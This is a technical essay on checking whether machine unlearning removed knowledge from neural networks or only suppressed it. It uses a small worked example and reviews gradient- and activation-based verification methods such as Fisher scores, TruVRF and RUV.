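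The zero SNIP scores are correct, since deleting any single weight from a network that already outputs zero changes nothing. The second-order pruning score, ½·w²·h, is also zero for every weight, for the same reason. But a verifier needs to know whether the facts could come back, and a zero SNIP score does not rule that out.

The scores coincide because of a general law, which Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues proved in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020). It covers feedforward networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, and with some similar units. If you add up weight times gradient, keeping the signs, over any set of weights that separates the input from the output, such as a full layer without biases, the total equals the output times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.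 The total therefore depends only on what the network does, so a verifier who adds up signed scores layer by layer is repeating the behavioural test with more computation.

Individual scores inside a layer can still vary, and SNIP drops their signs, so another kind of suppression can produce high scores. Suppose each fact has an extra weight bᵢ that is zero after training, and the output is g·(aᵢ + bᵢ). If unlearning sets bᵢ to −aᵢ, the output is again zero and every aᵢ is intact, but the SNIP score of each aᵢ is 0.5, about 28 times its value after training. The signed scores of aᵢ and bᵢ cancel, as the law requires.

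Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, report signs of this in a three-billion-weight Llama-3.2 model. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability, which shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that probability. Most of the unlearning methods they tried strengthened the lowering effects more than they weakened the raising ones. Suppression can thus leave SNIP scores at zero or raise them far above their starting values, depending on how it works.

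### What the Fisher picks up

The empirical Fisher, which doesn't depend on the size of the weight, does separate the two networks. It totals 4 with the gate closed and 0.25 with the facts erased. But both totals are far above the trained network's 0.0055, so a verifier who expected successful unlearning to lower the weights' importance would reject both networks, including the one whose facts were erased.

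Ataee and Triantafillou measure the distance from the original scores. By that measure, closing the gate shifts the scores by about 77,000% and erasing the facts shifts them by 2,400%, so suppression looks like a change 32 times as large as erasure. Erasing the facts lowers the true Fisher's total from 0.30 to 0.25, which is a more sensible result, but closing the gate raises it to 4.

The check on whether the top-scoring weights moved does worst. In the trained network, the gate has the highest score of the five weights by either measure, because all four facts depend on it. Closing the gate sets its weight to zero, so the check would pass that network even though it still holds all four facts. Erasing the facts leaves the gate's weight unchanged, so the check would fail a network that holds none of them.

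In this example, raw gradients can distinguish a closed gate from erased facts. Only g has a nonzero gradient when the gate is closed, and only the aᵢ do when the facts are erased. But telling the cases apart this way requires knowing which weight is the gate, and the weights in a large model aren't labeled. The pattern is also counterintuitive, because the weights that hold the facts have zero gradient when the gate is closed.

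Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, describe something similar in language models. They argue that unlearning mostly changes a few "cover layers", which hide the knowledge and keep gradients from reaching the layers that store it. To fix this, they move blocks of layers from the unlearned model back into the original model, where nothing covers them, and unlearn them again. Without this step, retraining could recover much more of the knowledge. That is consistent with blocked gradients, but the step also changes the procedure in other ways, such as unlearning one block at a time with the rest frozen, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. They choose the blocks by the size of the gradient on the forget set, which they use as a measure of "knowledge density". In the closed-gate network, this measure would place all the knowledge in the gate and none in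 the facts.

### One step of training

We now train each unlearned network for one step on fact 1 alone, with a learning rate of 0.5. With the gate closed, the gate's gradient has size 2, so g moves from 0 back to its old value of 1. All four facts return to 98.2%, including the three we didn't train on. g returns to exactly 1 in one step because of the learning rate. With a smaller rate it would take several steps, but the other three facts would still return with it.

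In the erased network, the same step moves a₁ from 0 to 0.25 in the right direction. Fact 1 rises to 56% and the others stay at 50%. They would stay there however long training on fact 1 continued, because that training gives a₂, a₃ and a₄ no gradient. This is why researchers test unlearned language models on forgotten facts held out of the retraining. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work from 1987 onwards in which training a network on some associations restored unrelated ones it had forgotten.

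### Changed scores, same network

The opposite error can occur without unlearning. Multiplying the trained network's g by 10 and dividing every aᵢ by 10 makes g 10 and gives each aᵢ a size of 0.4, but leaves every output unchanged. The gradient for each aᵢ contains a factor of g, so it becomes ten times larger, and its empirical Fisher value grows a hundredfold, from 0.00008 to 0.008. The gate's value falls a hundredfold, which takes it from the most important weight by this score to the least important.

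The distance from the original Fisher scores is about 325%, far above Ataee and Triantafillou's 1.5% threshold, so this network would count as substantially changed. Yet it answers every question as well as before, so a changed score does not imply that anything was lost. The SNIP scores stay the same under this rescaling because the tenfold changes in weight and gradient cancel, but they do not detect the closed gate. The Fisher scores have the opposite weakness.

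Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way. They were arguing against a theory that networks generalise well when the loss is flat around their weights, and they showed that rescaling the weights can make the loss around them arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction.

Language models allow it as well. An attention head, the part of a Transformer that determines which earlier tokens to draw on, multiplies the output of a "query" matrix by that of a "key" matrix, so doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the model's output unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved that rescaling heads in this way can put them in any order of gradient size. In his most dramatic case, Kim used gradients to choose 22 heads to prune from each of two rescaled copies of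 a sentiment classifier. The copies made identical predictions before pruning, but the choices differed in four heads, and accuracy after pruning was 51% for one and 95% for the other.

A factor of 10 is extreme. Kim examined eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance their paired matrices. Because Fisher values use squared gradients, these factors change them by at most about 43%. Ordinary training is also unlikely to rescale a network this much by accident. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) shows that when a network's output is the product of two weights, U and V, training in very small steps keeps U² − V² constant. By the same argument, training on the four facts in very small steps keeps g² minus the sum of the aᵢ² constant. This quantity is −63 in the trained network and about 99 in the rescaled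 one, so such training could not turn one into the other.

Kim points out, however, that some model compression tools routinely rescale paired weights. A developer who wanted to show a verifier a large shift could produce one this way in seconds.

Kim's simplest remedy is to balance each pair before scoring, so that both sides have the same norm. This gives g = 2.83 and |aᵢ| = 1.41 for both the trained network and its rescaled copy, so the discrepancy disappears. Balancing does not work on the closed gate, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

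Scale affects relearning too. If we close the gate of the rescaled network, so that g is 0 and each aᵢ has size 0.4, and take the same training step on fact 1, the gate moves only to 0.1 and all four facts rise to just 51%. Fact 1 comes back more slowly than it did in the erased network, where it reached 56%, so a tester who measured only that fact would mistake suppression for removal. The other three facts still indicate suppression, at 51% against 50%, but that is a small difference to base a conclusion on. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues more generally that, under standard optimizers, rescaled copies of one Transformer do not stay equivalent as training continues.

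### Closed gates in trained networks

The five-weight example shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the nearest thing to a closed gate in a real language model in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They treat each feed-forward layer as a set of value vectors, which hold knowledge, and coefficients, which determine how strongly an input activates each vector. The value vectors correspond roughly to the aᵢ and the coefficients to g. They unlearned well-known concepts from two seven-billion-weight models, then restored the original parts separately and measured how far the outputs returned to the original, on a scale where 1 is a full return.

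Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001, while restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning did not alter the stored knowledge but changed how the model retrieves it. The value-vector result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, since restoring the aᵢ behind a closed gate would achieve nothing whether or not unlearning had damaged them. The coefficient result is the main support for the conclusion, because the value vectors in that test were still those of the unlearned model. However, the coefficients came from running the original model on the same question, so they may have contained part of the answer, whereas setting g back to 1 cannot add any of it.

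*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using two-layer networks small enough to read. Each network learned to detect several combinations of inputs, and its weights show which ones. Gradient ascent stopped the networks from detecting one combination, but the weights that encode it still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before.

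The least realistic part of the constructed example is that it stops at exactly 50%. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built language models knowing in advance which ones contained a set of invented facts. Some had never learned the facts, and others had learned them and then unlearned them with the lower layers frozen, so the facts had to remain there. Both kinds answered about equally badly, but unlearning had pushed the probability of the right answer far below its level in the models that were never taught the facts.

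In the four-fact network, this corresponds to a gate below zero. At g = −0.25, the right answer gets a probability of 27%, and the SNIP score of each aᵢ is 0.18, ten times its value after training. The scores are therefore exactly zero only if unlearning stops exactly at chance, and in practice a verifier is more likely to find that suppression has raised them.

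## Two checks for image classifiers that read gradients

Two groups have built gradient-based unlearning checks for image classifiers, both in response to problems with the alternatives. Becker and Liebig (2022) argue in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* that comparing a model with a retrained reference is impractical, because anyone who can retrain hardly needs unlearning. They also argue that a failed attempt to extract the forgotten data is weak evidence of unlearning, since the attacker may have chosen poor settings or somebody may invent a better attack. They wanted a number that a verifier could compute from the model and the forget set with less computation than retraining takes.

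They also wanted the score to measure only forgetting. If it also rewarded good performance on the retain set, a developer could raise it by improving that performance without making the model forget any more of the forget set.

### One number for the whole network

Becker and Liebig start from the Fisher information matrix, which they interpret as the amount of information that the weights carry about a dataset. The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so they keep only the diagonal and approximate it by averaging squared gradients. Their formal definition is the true Fisher, but the approximation uses the labels that come with the data, which makes it the diagonal empirical Fisher. They add this up over all the weights, which gives the trace of the matrix, and take the reciprocal:

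efficacy = 1 / (empirical Fisher on the forget set, summed over all weights)

Despite the name, a lower score means better forgetting, and zero would be ideal. They don't expect most methods to get near zero, because even a model retrained without the forget set generalises to it from the remaining data. They also don't know the best attainable score, so they offer the metric as a way to compare methods.

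Their argument for why lower is better isn't quite consistent. They describe the trace both as information about the data and as epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from a lack of knowledge). They argue that unlearning should lower the information and raise the uncertainty, but the same number can't both fall and rise. A simpler reason to expect the trace to rise is that gradients tend to grow with the prediction error, which makes the score largely a measure of error.

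The score is slow to compute on a large forget set because it needs a separate gradient for every example. Becker and Liebig prove that the score is at most 1 divided by the squared length of the average gradient, a bound that takes only one gradient computation for the whole set. The bound leaves out the variance of the gradient across examples. In their experiments, it was about ten times higher than the score but kept the same ordering.

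### How the score behaved

They tested the score on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with 100 images per class and a small fully connected network. They trained 20 networks on each dataset and made them forget between 1% and 100% of one class, using three methods:

- Retraining starts again without the forget set.
- Amnesiac unlearning keeps a record of every training update and subtracts each one whose batch contained a forget-set image.
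- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, with less noise on the weights that matter most to the retain set.

Becker and Liebig predicted that unlearning would always lower the score. They also predicted that a lower score would always mean a less successful membership inference attack, which tries to work out whether an image was in the training data. The results for retraining mostly fitted both predictions, but they rejected both because of the results for Amnesiac unlearning.

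Amnesiac unlearning lowered the score below its value in the trained network. But the score rose again as the networks forgot more of the class, even though the attacks became less successful. The method reverses more updates when it has more images to forget, which moves the network back towards its untrained state and the score towards the untrained network's score. An untrained network has learned nothing about the images, yet its score implies that it has forgotten them less thoroughly than a network with fewer updates reversed. The method also reduced the networks' accuracy almost to chance. After they forgot the whole class, their accuracy on the remaining MNIST training images was 13%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits.

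Fisher forgetting caused the opposite problem. It lowered the score slightly, which should indicate some forgetting, but the networks still classified every MNIST image in the forget set correctly, so the capability had not even been suppressed.

Unlearning was even harder to verify for single images. Trained networks' scores on one image ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³, and unlearning that image hardly changed them. A person who asks a company to delete one photograph therefore could not use this score to check whether the company had done so.

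Becker and Liebig conclude that the score is useful for methods that move the weights towards those of a retrained model. This severely limits its use to a verifier, who would have little left to check if they already knew that the supplier's method did this.

They also describe resetting a network's final classifier layers to random values. The network then performs badly, but its earlier layers still extract the same features, so it retains information about the training data. They use this example to argue against accuracy tests and attacks, but it is an equally strong objection to their own score. The reset raises the error on the forget set without changing the features that feed the classifier, so the gradients in the classifier grow and the score falls.

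The four-fact network is an extreme case of this. For each of the network's three states, the table gives the score, the bound that takes less compute, and the score that the true Fisher would give. In every row, lower values mean better forgetting.

| | Trained | Gate closed | Facts erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy score | 182 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Cheaper bound | 190 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Score with the true Fisher | 3.3 | 0.25 | 4 |

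The efficacy score correctly puts the trained network last. But it rates forgetting as 16 times better in the closed gate, which leaves all four facts in the weights, than in the erased network, whose facts are gone. Using the true Fisher doesn't help, because it puts the erased network last, behind the trained network, which still answers every question. Rescaling the trained network's weights by a factor of 10 changes none of its answers but lowers the efficacy score from 182 to 31. A verifier who took any fall in the score as forgetting would accept this network too.

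### Training a model briefly to see how it reacts

In *TruVRF*, Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024) ask the narrower question of whether a company carried out a deletion request. In their setting, a data provider collects images from many contributors and sells them to companies that train models. When a contributor withdraws, the data provider passes on the request, receives a copy of the new model and checks it.

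The company has reasons to cheat, since unlearning costs money and the withdrawn images may be valuable. The paper considers three kinds of dishonest supplier. A neglecting supplier returns the old model unchanged. A lazy supplier unlearns only part of the data. A deceiving supplier unlearns the right number of images from the right class, but chooses images that belong to other people.

TruVRF has a check for each of these, and all of them use model sensitivity. To compute it, the verifier trains the model briefly on images of one class, divides each weight's change by the learning rate, and adds up the absolute values. For one step of plain gradient descent, this equals the gradient magnitude |g| summed over the whole network. Like the efficacy score, model sensitivity is a single number that doesn't show which weights matter.

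An earlier paper by the same group used this quantity to attack federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own devices. The attack revealed what kinds of data a user held. A model that has seen few images of a class reacts strongly to more of them, because it still has a lot to learn. Chunyi Zhou and colleagues therefore reasoned that removing images of a class from the training data should raise the sensitivity for that class.

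The class check is meant to catch suppliers that neglect to unlearn. The verifier measures the sensitivity of the original and the new model on test images of each class. If the two models' sensitivities for the target class differ by less than a threshold (the paper suggests 1%), the verifier concludes that the supplier did not unlearn that class.

The volume check is meant to catch lazy suppliers by estimating how many images they removed. The verifier trains a series of "shadow" models on 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 images of the class, to find out how much sensitivity changes per hundred images. Dividing the change in sensitivity between the supplier's two models by this rate gives the estimate.

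The sample check is designed to catch suppliers who try to deceive the verifier. The verifier compares the new model's sensitivity on the forget-set images with its sensitivity on test images of the same class. If the supplier was honest, the model was trained on neither group, so the two values should be close. If the forget-set images are still in the training data, the model is less sensitive to them than to the test images. The test images partly replace a retrained reference model, because they show this model's sensitivity to images it wasn't trained on.

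### What TruVRF's accuracy measures

The main experiments used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and RAF-DB (facial expressions). In most of them, honest unlearning meant retraining from scratch. Chunyi Zhou and colleagues also tried SISA, which splits the data among several sub-models and retrains only the affected ones, and a relabelling method, which gives the forget-set images random wrong labels and continues training. The table gives the range over the three datasets.

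| Check | Retraining | SISA | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class: correct verdicts | 89–93% | 89–92% | 88–94% |
| Volume: average error in the estimate | 4.8–8.2% | 6.1–9.6% | 10.1–12.1% |
| Sample: correct verdicts | 90–92% | 84–86% | 88–90% |

The class check is less useful than its accuracy suggests. The paper's neglecting supplier returns the original weights unchanged, and the verifier holds both models, so comparing the two files would always expose the supplier. The check would only be worth running against a supplier who altered the weights without forgetting anything.

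With retraining, the paper's volume estimates are consistently too low: all twelve, covering four request sizes on each of three datasets, fall short of the true number. For example, the average estimate was 470 when the supplier had removed 500 CIFAR-10 images. An honest supplier therefore seems to have removed slightly fewer images than requested. If the verifier tolerates a shortfall of up to 10% to allow for this, a lazy supplier gets the same margin.

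The sample check did better against its main competitor, a membership inference attack. The attack reached 88% accuracy when the model had overfitted its training data, but only 52%, close to chance, when it hadn't. The sample check reached 92%. It took 52 seconds, while the attack took more than two hours, most of it spent training shadow models.

Still, these experiments mostly test whether the check can distinguish complete removal from no removal, and suppression lies between the two. Relabelling is the closest they come to testing suppression. Training on wrong labels makes the model worse on the forget set, so the gradients grow and the model passes the check. The paper counts this as a correct verdict, and it is correct about whether the supplier acted. But the relabelled network could pass while still holding most of what it had learned from those images.

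In the four-fact network, summing the gradient magnitudes gives a sensitivity of 0.09 after training, 2 with the gate closed and 0.5 with the facts erased. Both kinds of unlearning would easily pass the class check, and suppressing the facts changes the sensitivity more than erasing them does.

The sample check also can't confirm the loss of a capability. It can confirm what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, which has a different goal. A network properly retrained without 100 of its thousands of dog pictures will still recognise dogs.

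Chunyi Zhou and colleagues limit their claims to classifiers, and mostly to images. They call verification for generative models, including language models, an open challenge. The volume check depends on knowing how many examples of a class the training data contained, and no such count exists for biological weapons knowledge.

### Comparing activations instead

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Lei Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) make two criticisms of TruVRF, whose first author is Chunyi Zhou. The first is practical: the verifier needs all the weights and has to run the backward passes that compute gradients. The second is that the gradient of the standard loss contains the prediction error, the same factor p_k − y_k as before, so the check still depends on the model's output. The second is more serious because a supplier can make outputs look unlearned while leaving the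 rest of the network unchanged.

Their alternative, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), uses only activations. The verifier runs the original and the unlearned model on the same images and compares the activations inside them. For each image, RUV measures four things:

- how far the set of active units has changed;
- how far the whole list of activations has turned, measured by the angle between the old and new lists;
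- how many of the image's ten nearest neighbours, among a fixed set of reference images, have been replaced by others;
- how far the image has dropped in a ranking of how closely images resemble their nearest reference image with a compatible label.

Any further training changes activations, so a change on the forget set proves little by itself. RUV makes the same measurements on an equal number of images that the model should retain. For requests to forget individual samples, these images come from the same classes as the forgotten ones. Subtracting the retained average from the forget-set average leaves the change specific to the target. Ataee and Triantafillou use the same idea in their adjacency gap, which they compute from Fisher scores, whereas RUV uses quantities that do not contain the output error.

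RUV then tests whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce. It shuffles the "forget" and "retain" labels among the images 1,000 times and recalculates the four gaps each time to see how large they get when the labels mean nothing. It expresses each real gap in units of this random variation and takes the second largest of the four. The model passes if that value exceeds about 95% of the values from the shuffled labels. Using the second largest requires at least two measurements to show a large gap, but they can be any two, because unlearning methods differ in what they disturb.

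Removing the retained images lowered accuracy in a controlled test from 99.1% to 84.2% for class requests and from 95.7% to 77.4% for sample requests.

### How RUV compares with TruVRF

Lei Zhou and colleagues tested both checks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces. Their networks were larger than the small convolutional ones in TruVRF's main experiments. They applied six unlearning methods, including retraining, SISA and SalUn. A class request covered one class or person, and a sample request covered 10% of the training images.

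RUV's headline accuracies, 98.9% for class requests and 94.9% for sample requests, are the rates at which it accepted models that had gone through one of the six methods. A check that accepted every model would score 100%, so these figures mean little without the rejection rates. To measure those, the researchers submitted models whose outputs had been made to look unlearned but whose internal activations had been left alone.

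| | TruVRF | RUV |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts unlearned models, class requests (FaceScrub) | 88% | 99% |
| Accepts unlearned models, sample requests (all three datasets) | 84% | 95% |
| Rejects disguised models, class requests | 15.7% | 99.5% |
| Rejects disguised models, sample requests | 79.6% | 99.8% |
| Time for one sample check | 91 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Peak GPU memory for one sample check | 2,528 MB | 1,684 MB |

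These TruVRF results come from a paper that proposes a rival method, which is a reason for some caution. But in that paper TruVRF accepted 92% of sample requests on retrained CIFAR-10 models, close to the 90% reported in TruVRF's own paper, so the test doesn't seem to have put TruVRF at a disadvantage.

TruVRF's 15.7% is the most important result in the table for gradient checks in general. The trained classifiers in that test had intact internals and a disguised output, much like the closed gate, and TruVRF accepted about 84% of them as unlearned. It did far better on sample requests because it recomputed the predictions from the submitted model, and the disguise in those tests was outside the computation that produced the gradients. When the disguise did affect that computation, it increased the error and therefore the gradients, which the check wrongly counted as forgetting.

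RUV rejects these models because the activations it compares haven't changed, but it might accept other kinds of suppression. Three of its four measurements detect change in any direction, and activations can change without the network losing the underlying knowledge. RMU, for instance, scrambles the activations on hazardous text and leaves those on ordinary text nearly unchanged. A language-model version of RUV that measured the affected layers would very probably accept a model treated with RMU, whether or not the knowledge was gone.

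Lei Zhou and colleagues tested a change that leaves the knowledge in place. They trained models for ten more epochs on the forget set with the correct labels, which should strengthen the knowledge. RUV rejected 96.8% of these models for class requests and 92.9% for sample requests. This is encouraging, but the test may have been easy. The original models already classified about 99% of such images correctly, so the extra training had little error to correct and may have barely changed the activations. A method that deliberately scrambles activations would be a harder test.

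They also argue that forging internal evidence would not save a dishonest supplier any effort. The direct way to forge it, they say, is to unlearn the data properly and then imitate the resulting activations, which takes more work than submitting the properly unlearned model. That reasoning applies only to a supplier who needs a genuine model to copy. RUV requires a sufficiently large change concentrated on the forget set, and it does not compare that change with what retraining would have produced.

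### A procedure that ran and a capability that is gone

In both the TruVRF and RUV experiments, a verdict counts as correct if it matches whether the model went through an unlearning procedure. The experimenters know this for every model, so the experiment is clean. But 98.9% is then the accuracy of detecting that the procedure was run, which is a weaker result than showing that a capability is absent.

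In the RUV tests on sample requests, networks retrained without 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images still classified 92.5% of those images correctly, because they had learned the same classes from the remaining images. RUV correctly accepted 96.1% of these networks, since the supplier had done everything the request required. Acceptance therefore does not show that a network can no longer recognise the removed images.

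RUV can also accept partial unlearning. Lei Zhou and colleagues retrained networks with only part of the requested data left out, and RUV checked each against the full request. When the retraining left out a quarter of the requested data, RUV accepted 6.8% of the networks for class requests and 3.7% for sample requests. When it left out three quarters, RUV accepted 84.2% and 64.7%. A supplier who kept a quarter of the class would therefore usually pass, whereas TruVRF's volume check is designed to detect a shortfall of that size.

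For a deletion request, evidence that the supplier carried out the unlearning may be enough, especially if the supplier used retraining, which removes the data's influence by construction. But developers mostly use approximate methods to remove dangerous knowledge from language models, and it is unclear whether those methods work. A verifier could be certain that a developer had run RMU and still not know what knowledge remained in the weights.

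### What a verifier must have and must trust

All of these checks need the forget set except TruVRF's class check, which uses test images of the target class. Supplying the forget set is simple when a data provider already holds the images. For biological or cyber weapons knowledge, the verifier would need either the material that the developer wanted the model to unlearn or a substitute, and someone would have to show that the substitute covers that material well enough.

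The checks differ in what access to the model they need. Becker and Liebig's score and TruVRF require the full weights, because the verifier must compute gradients. RUV requires software that runs both models and records their activations, so the supplier can keep the weights and gradients private. But RUV also needs retained training images and a set of reference images, whereas TruVRF's class and sample checks use test images instead of retained ones.

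TruVRF's class and volume checks and all of RUV also compare the new model with the original. Becker and Liebig's score doesn't require the original in principle, but a single score can't be interpreted on its own, so in practice the verifier needs the original model's score too. If the supplier produces the "original" only after the deletion request arrives, the verifier has to trust that it is the right one. TruVRF's setting partly solves this, because the contract with the data provider requires the supplier to hand over a trained model for later audits, and a copy the verifier received before the request is much harder to dispute.

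None of the checks can establish that the supplier submitted the model it actually uses. The supplier could apply unlearning properly to one copy, send that copy to the verifier and keep serving customers with the original. Lei Zhou and colleagues treat this problem as outside their method's scope and assume that the recording software accurately reports the submitted model's activations. A verifier could ask the public service and the submitted copy the same questions and compare the answers. This would catch a careless substitution, but a supplier who recognised the verifier's questions could answer them using the unlearned copy.

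Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one verification criterion and failed another, and they warn that suppliers could publish only favorable results. A verifier should therefore choose the checks and their thresholds before the supplier submits anything.

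## An experiment that swapped the high-scoring weights for random ones

Checking whether the top-scoring weights moved makes sense only if those weights hold the capability. If they do, a method that changes them should erase more of the capability than the same method applied to an equal number of random weights. SalUn computes its mask before unlearning starts, so an experimenter can easily test this by swapping the mask for a random one and leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

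### The evidence for SalUn's mask

Relabelling trains the network on forget-set images with random wrong labels. SalUn's mask limits this training to the half of the weights with the largest forget-set gradients. Fan and colleagues tested relabelling with and without the mask by making an 18-layer network forget a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. They compared the result with a network retrained without those images on four measures: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and test images, and the result of a membership inference attack. The mask reduced the average gap between the two networks from 7.15 to 1.15 percentage points, nearly all of it through a smaller gap on the attack. When they used gradient ascent instead of relabelling, the mask hardly helped (4.12 against 4.06).

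These comparisons change how many weights the method updates as well as which ones, so updating any half of the weights might have helped as much. Fan and colleagues did test a random mask on an image generator being trained to forget airplanes. Some airplane pictures turned to noise, and pictures of other classes got worse. However, they show only sample pictures for the random mask. None of these tests measures whether knowledge remains inside the network.

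### Four masks and one procedure

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran the missing comparison. They used ResNet-18, the same 18-layer architecture, and made it forget one whole class at a time. They did this for all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and for ten of the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, with three random seeds each. For every class they compared four conditions:

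- The saliency mask contains the half of the weights with the largest forget-set gradients, as in SalUn.
- The random mask contains a random half of the weights.
- The Fisher mask contains the half with the highest diagonal empirical Fisher, which they approximated by squaring the gradient of each batch rather than each example.
- With no mask, every weight can change.

All four conditions started from the same trained network, used the same relabelling loss and learning rate, and ran for ten passes through the data. Weights outside a mask did not change. Habbati and colleagues also trained a reference network for each class, leaving out all images of that class.

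They then looked for the forgotten class in the activations just before the final classifier, where the network represents each image as 512 numbers. Their main test, prototype recovery, requires no training. It averages these numbers over five labelled images of the forgotten class to get a prototype, then assigns other images of that class to the nearest class prototype and counts how many are assigned correctly.

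They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, keeping the network's weights fixed and using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. The score is the share of forgotten-class images that the probe classifies correctly.

Habbati and colleagues wanted to show that the masks give the same result. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it may find no difference when there are too few data. They therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction. It combines two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true difference is −5 points or lower and the other against the hypothesis that it is +5 or higher. If both hypotheses are rejected, the difference lies within the 5-point margin. They fixed this margin in advance, slightly above the 3 to 4 points by which recovery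 varied between seeds on CIFAR-10. They averaged the results for each class over its three seeds and counted each class as one observation.

### The forgotten class was still there

Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% whether unlearning used the saliency mask, the random mask or no mask. The prototype recovery results were very different.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.3% | 67.9% |
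| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the equivalence test showed that every difference between the masks was within the 5-point margin (p < 0.001). Habbati and colleagues also tried masks containing 10%, 30% and 70% of the weights on three classes. The saliency mask had no consistent advantage at any of these sizes.

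The gap to the retrained reference is about 52 points, so all four conditions suppressed the class without removing it. (The reference trained for 40 passes through the data and the original network for 182, which may account for some of the gap. It doesn't affect the comparison between masks.)

Whichever weights it changed, unlearning lowered recovery by at most about one point from the original network's 94.3%, far short of the reference's 41.5%. The experiment therefore shows that choosing weights by score did not turn this kind of relabelling into removal. It is weaker evidence about where the network held the class, because no condition erased enough to reveal whether some weights were a better choice than others.

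The class may also have survived because of how the images were relabeled. I suspect that the code gave every forget-set image the next label instead of a random one. In all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the most common wrong answer after unlearning was the next class in the dataset's numbering. Airplanes were most often misclassified as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and trucks, which come last, as airplanes. In CIFAR-100, which numbers its classes alphabetically, apples were most often misclassified as aquarium fish and roses as sea. Random labels would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Habbati and colleagues instead attribute the agreement between masks to the geometry of the network's features.

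If so, the network only had to rename the class and could keep its images clustered together. The images did stay clustered, with a silhouette score of 0.66 before unlearning and 0.62 after SalUn, compared with −0.09 in the reference. This score approaches 1 for a tight, separate cluster and falls to zero or below when a group overlaps its neighbours. The comparison between masks is still fair because all of them used the same labels, but truly random labels might break up the cluster more.

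### Why CIFAR-100 settles less

On CIFAR-100, the retrained reference scores 25.5%, the same as the network unlearned with the saliency mask, and even an untrained network scores 22.4%, so a low score on this dataset is poor evidence of removal. Scores can also vary widely between seeds. With no mask, recovery of the maple tree class was 12.8% with one seed and 56.8% with another. The equivalence tests between the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask were all inconclusive on this measure, and Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes for a conclusive result.

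They rely on the linear probe instead, where the masks differed by at most 0.6 points and passed the equivalence test. But features learned from other classes are nearly enough for the probe to recognise a class the network has never seen. It identifies 87.4% of forgotten-class images in the retrained reference and 92.5% after SalUn (91.8% and 98.0% on CIFAR-10). SalUn and the reference are only about 5 or 6 points apart, so the masks could pass a test with a 5-point margin despite almost any difference worth finding. The observed differences are better evidence of equivalence than the passed test, because they are much smaller than the margin.

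A high probe score is also hard to interpret without a reference score. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that SCRUB, another unlearning method, reduced accuracy on forgotten classes to between 0% and about 5%, while linear probes still identified 56% to 78% of the images. The low output accuracy is therefore misleading, but a network retrained without those classes might score as well on the probe.

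### Are the gradients concentrated in the late layers?

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal results to what they call gradient concentration. Before applying any mask, they summed the squared forget-set gradients of the weights in each part of the network. In ResNet-18, which has an initial layer, four blocks and a final classifier, the last two blocks and the classifier accounted for about 92% of the total on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that the update therefore acts mostly on the late layers whichever mask is used, so the choice of weights makes little difference.

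The activations fit this account. After unlearning, activations in the first three blocks were still very similar to the original network's, but those in the last block had changed a lot. This pattern was nearly the same for every mask.

The late layers have 92% of the gradient energy, but they also hold about 94% of the weights, as calculated from the figures given for how the saliency mask divides among the layers. The average late weight therefore has no more gradient energy than the average early weight, and on CIFAR-100 the average early weight has more than three times as much. Energy is somewhat concentrated in the last block and the classifier, which hold 75% of the weights and have about 83% of the energy on CIFAR-10. The gradient of the relabelling loss, which the updates follow, is more concentrated on CIFAR-10, with 99% of its energy in the late layers. Still, a random half of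 this network's weights would be mostly late ones even if the gradients were spread evenly.

Habbati and colleagues tested their explanation by freezing the last block and the classifier, which forced the updates into the early layers and left about a quarter of the weights free to change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. They accept that this refutes part of their explanation, since unlearning didn't need the late layers to suppress the class. The test also treats the third block as early, although the 92% figure counts it as late, and that block supplies about three quarters of the "early" weights.

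On CIFAR-10, early updates left prototype recovery at 92.1%, about the same as the other conditions. On CIFAR-100, they left it at 59.0%, compared with 25.5% for SalUn, by far the largest effect of location in the study. The probe detected the class almost equally well in both cases (92.2% and 92.5%). Late updates moved the images away from their prototype, to the level of the retrained reference, without making the class harder to separate from the others. A verifier who used only prototype recovery could mistake this shift for removal.

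### Do different classes have different top weights?

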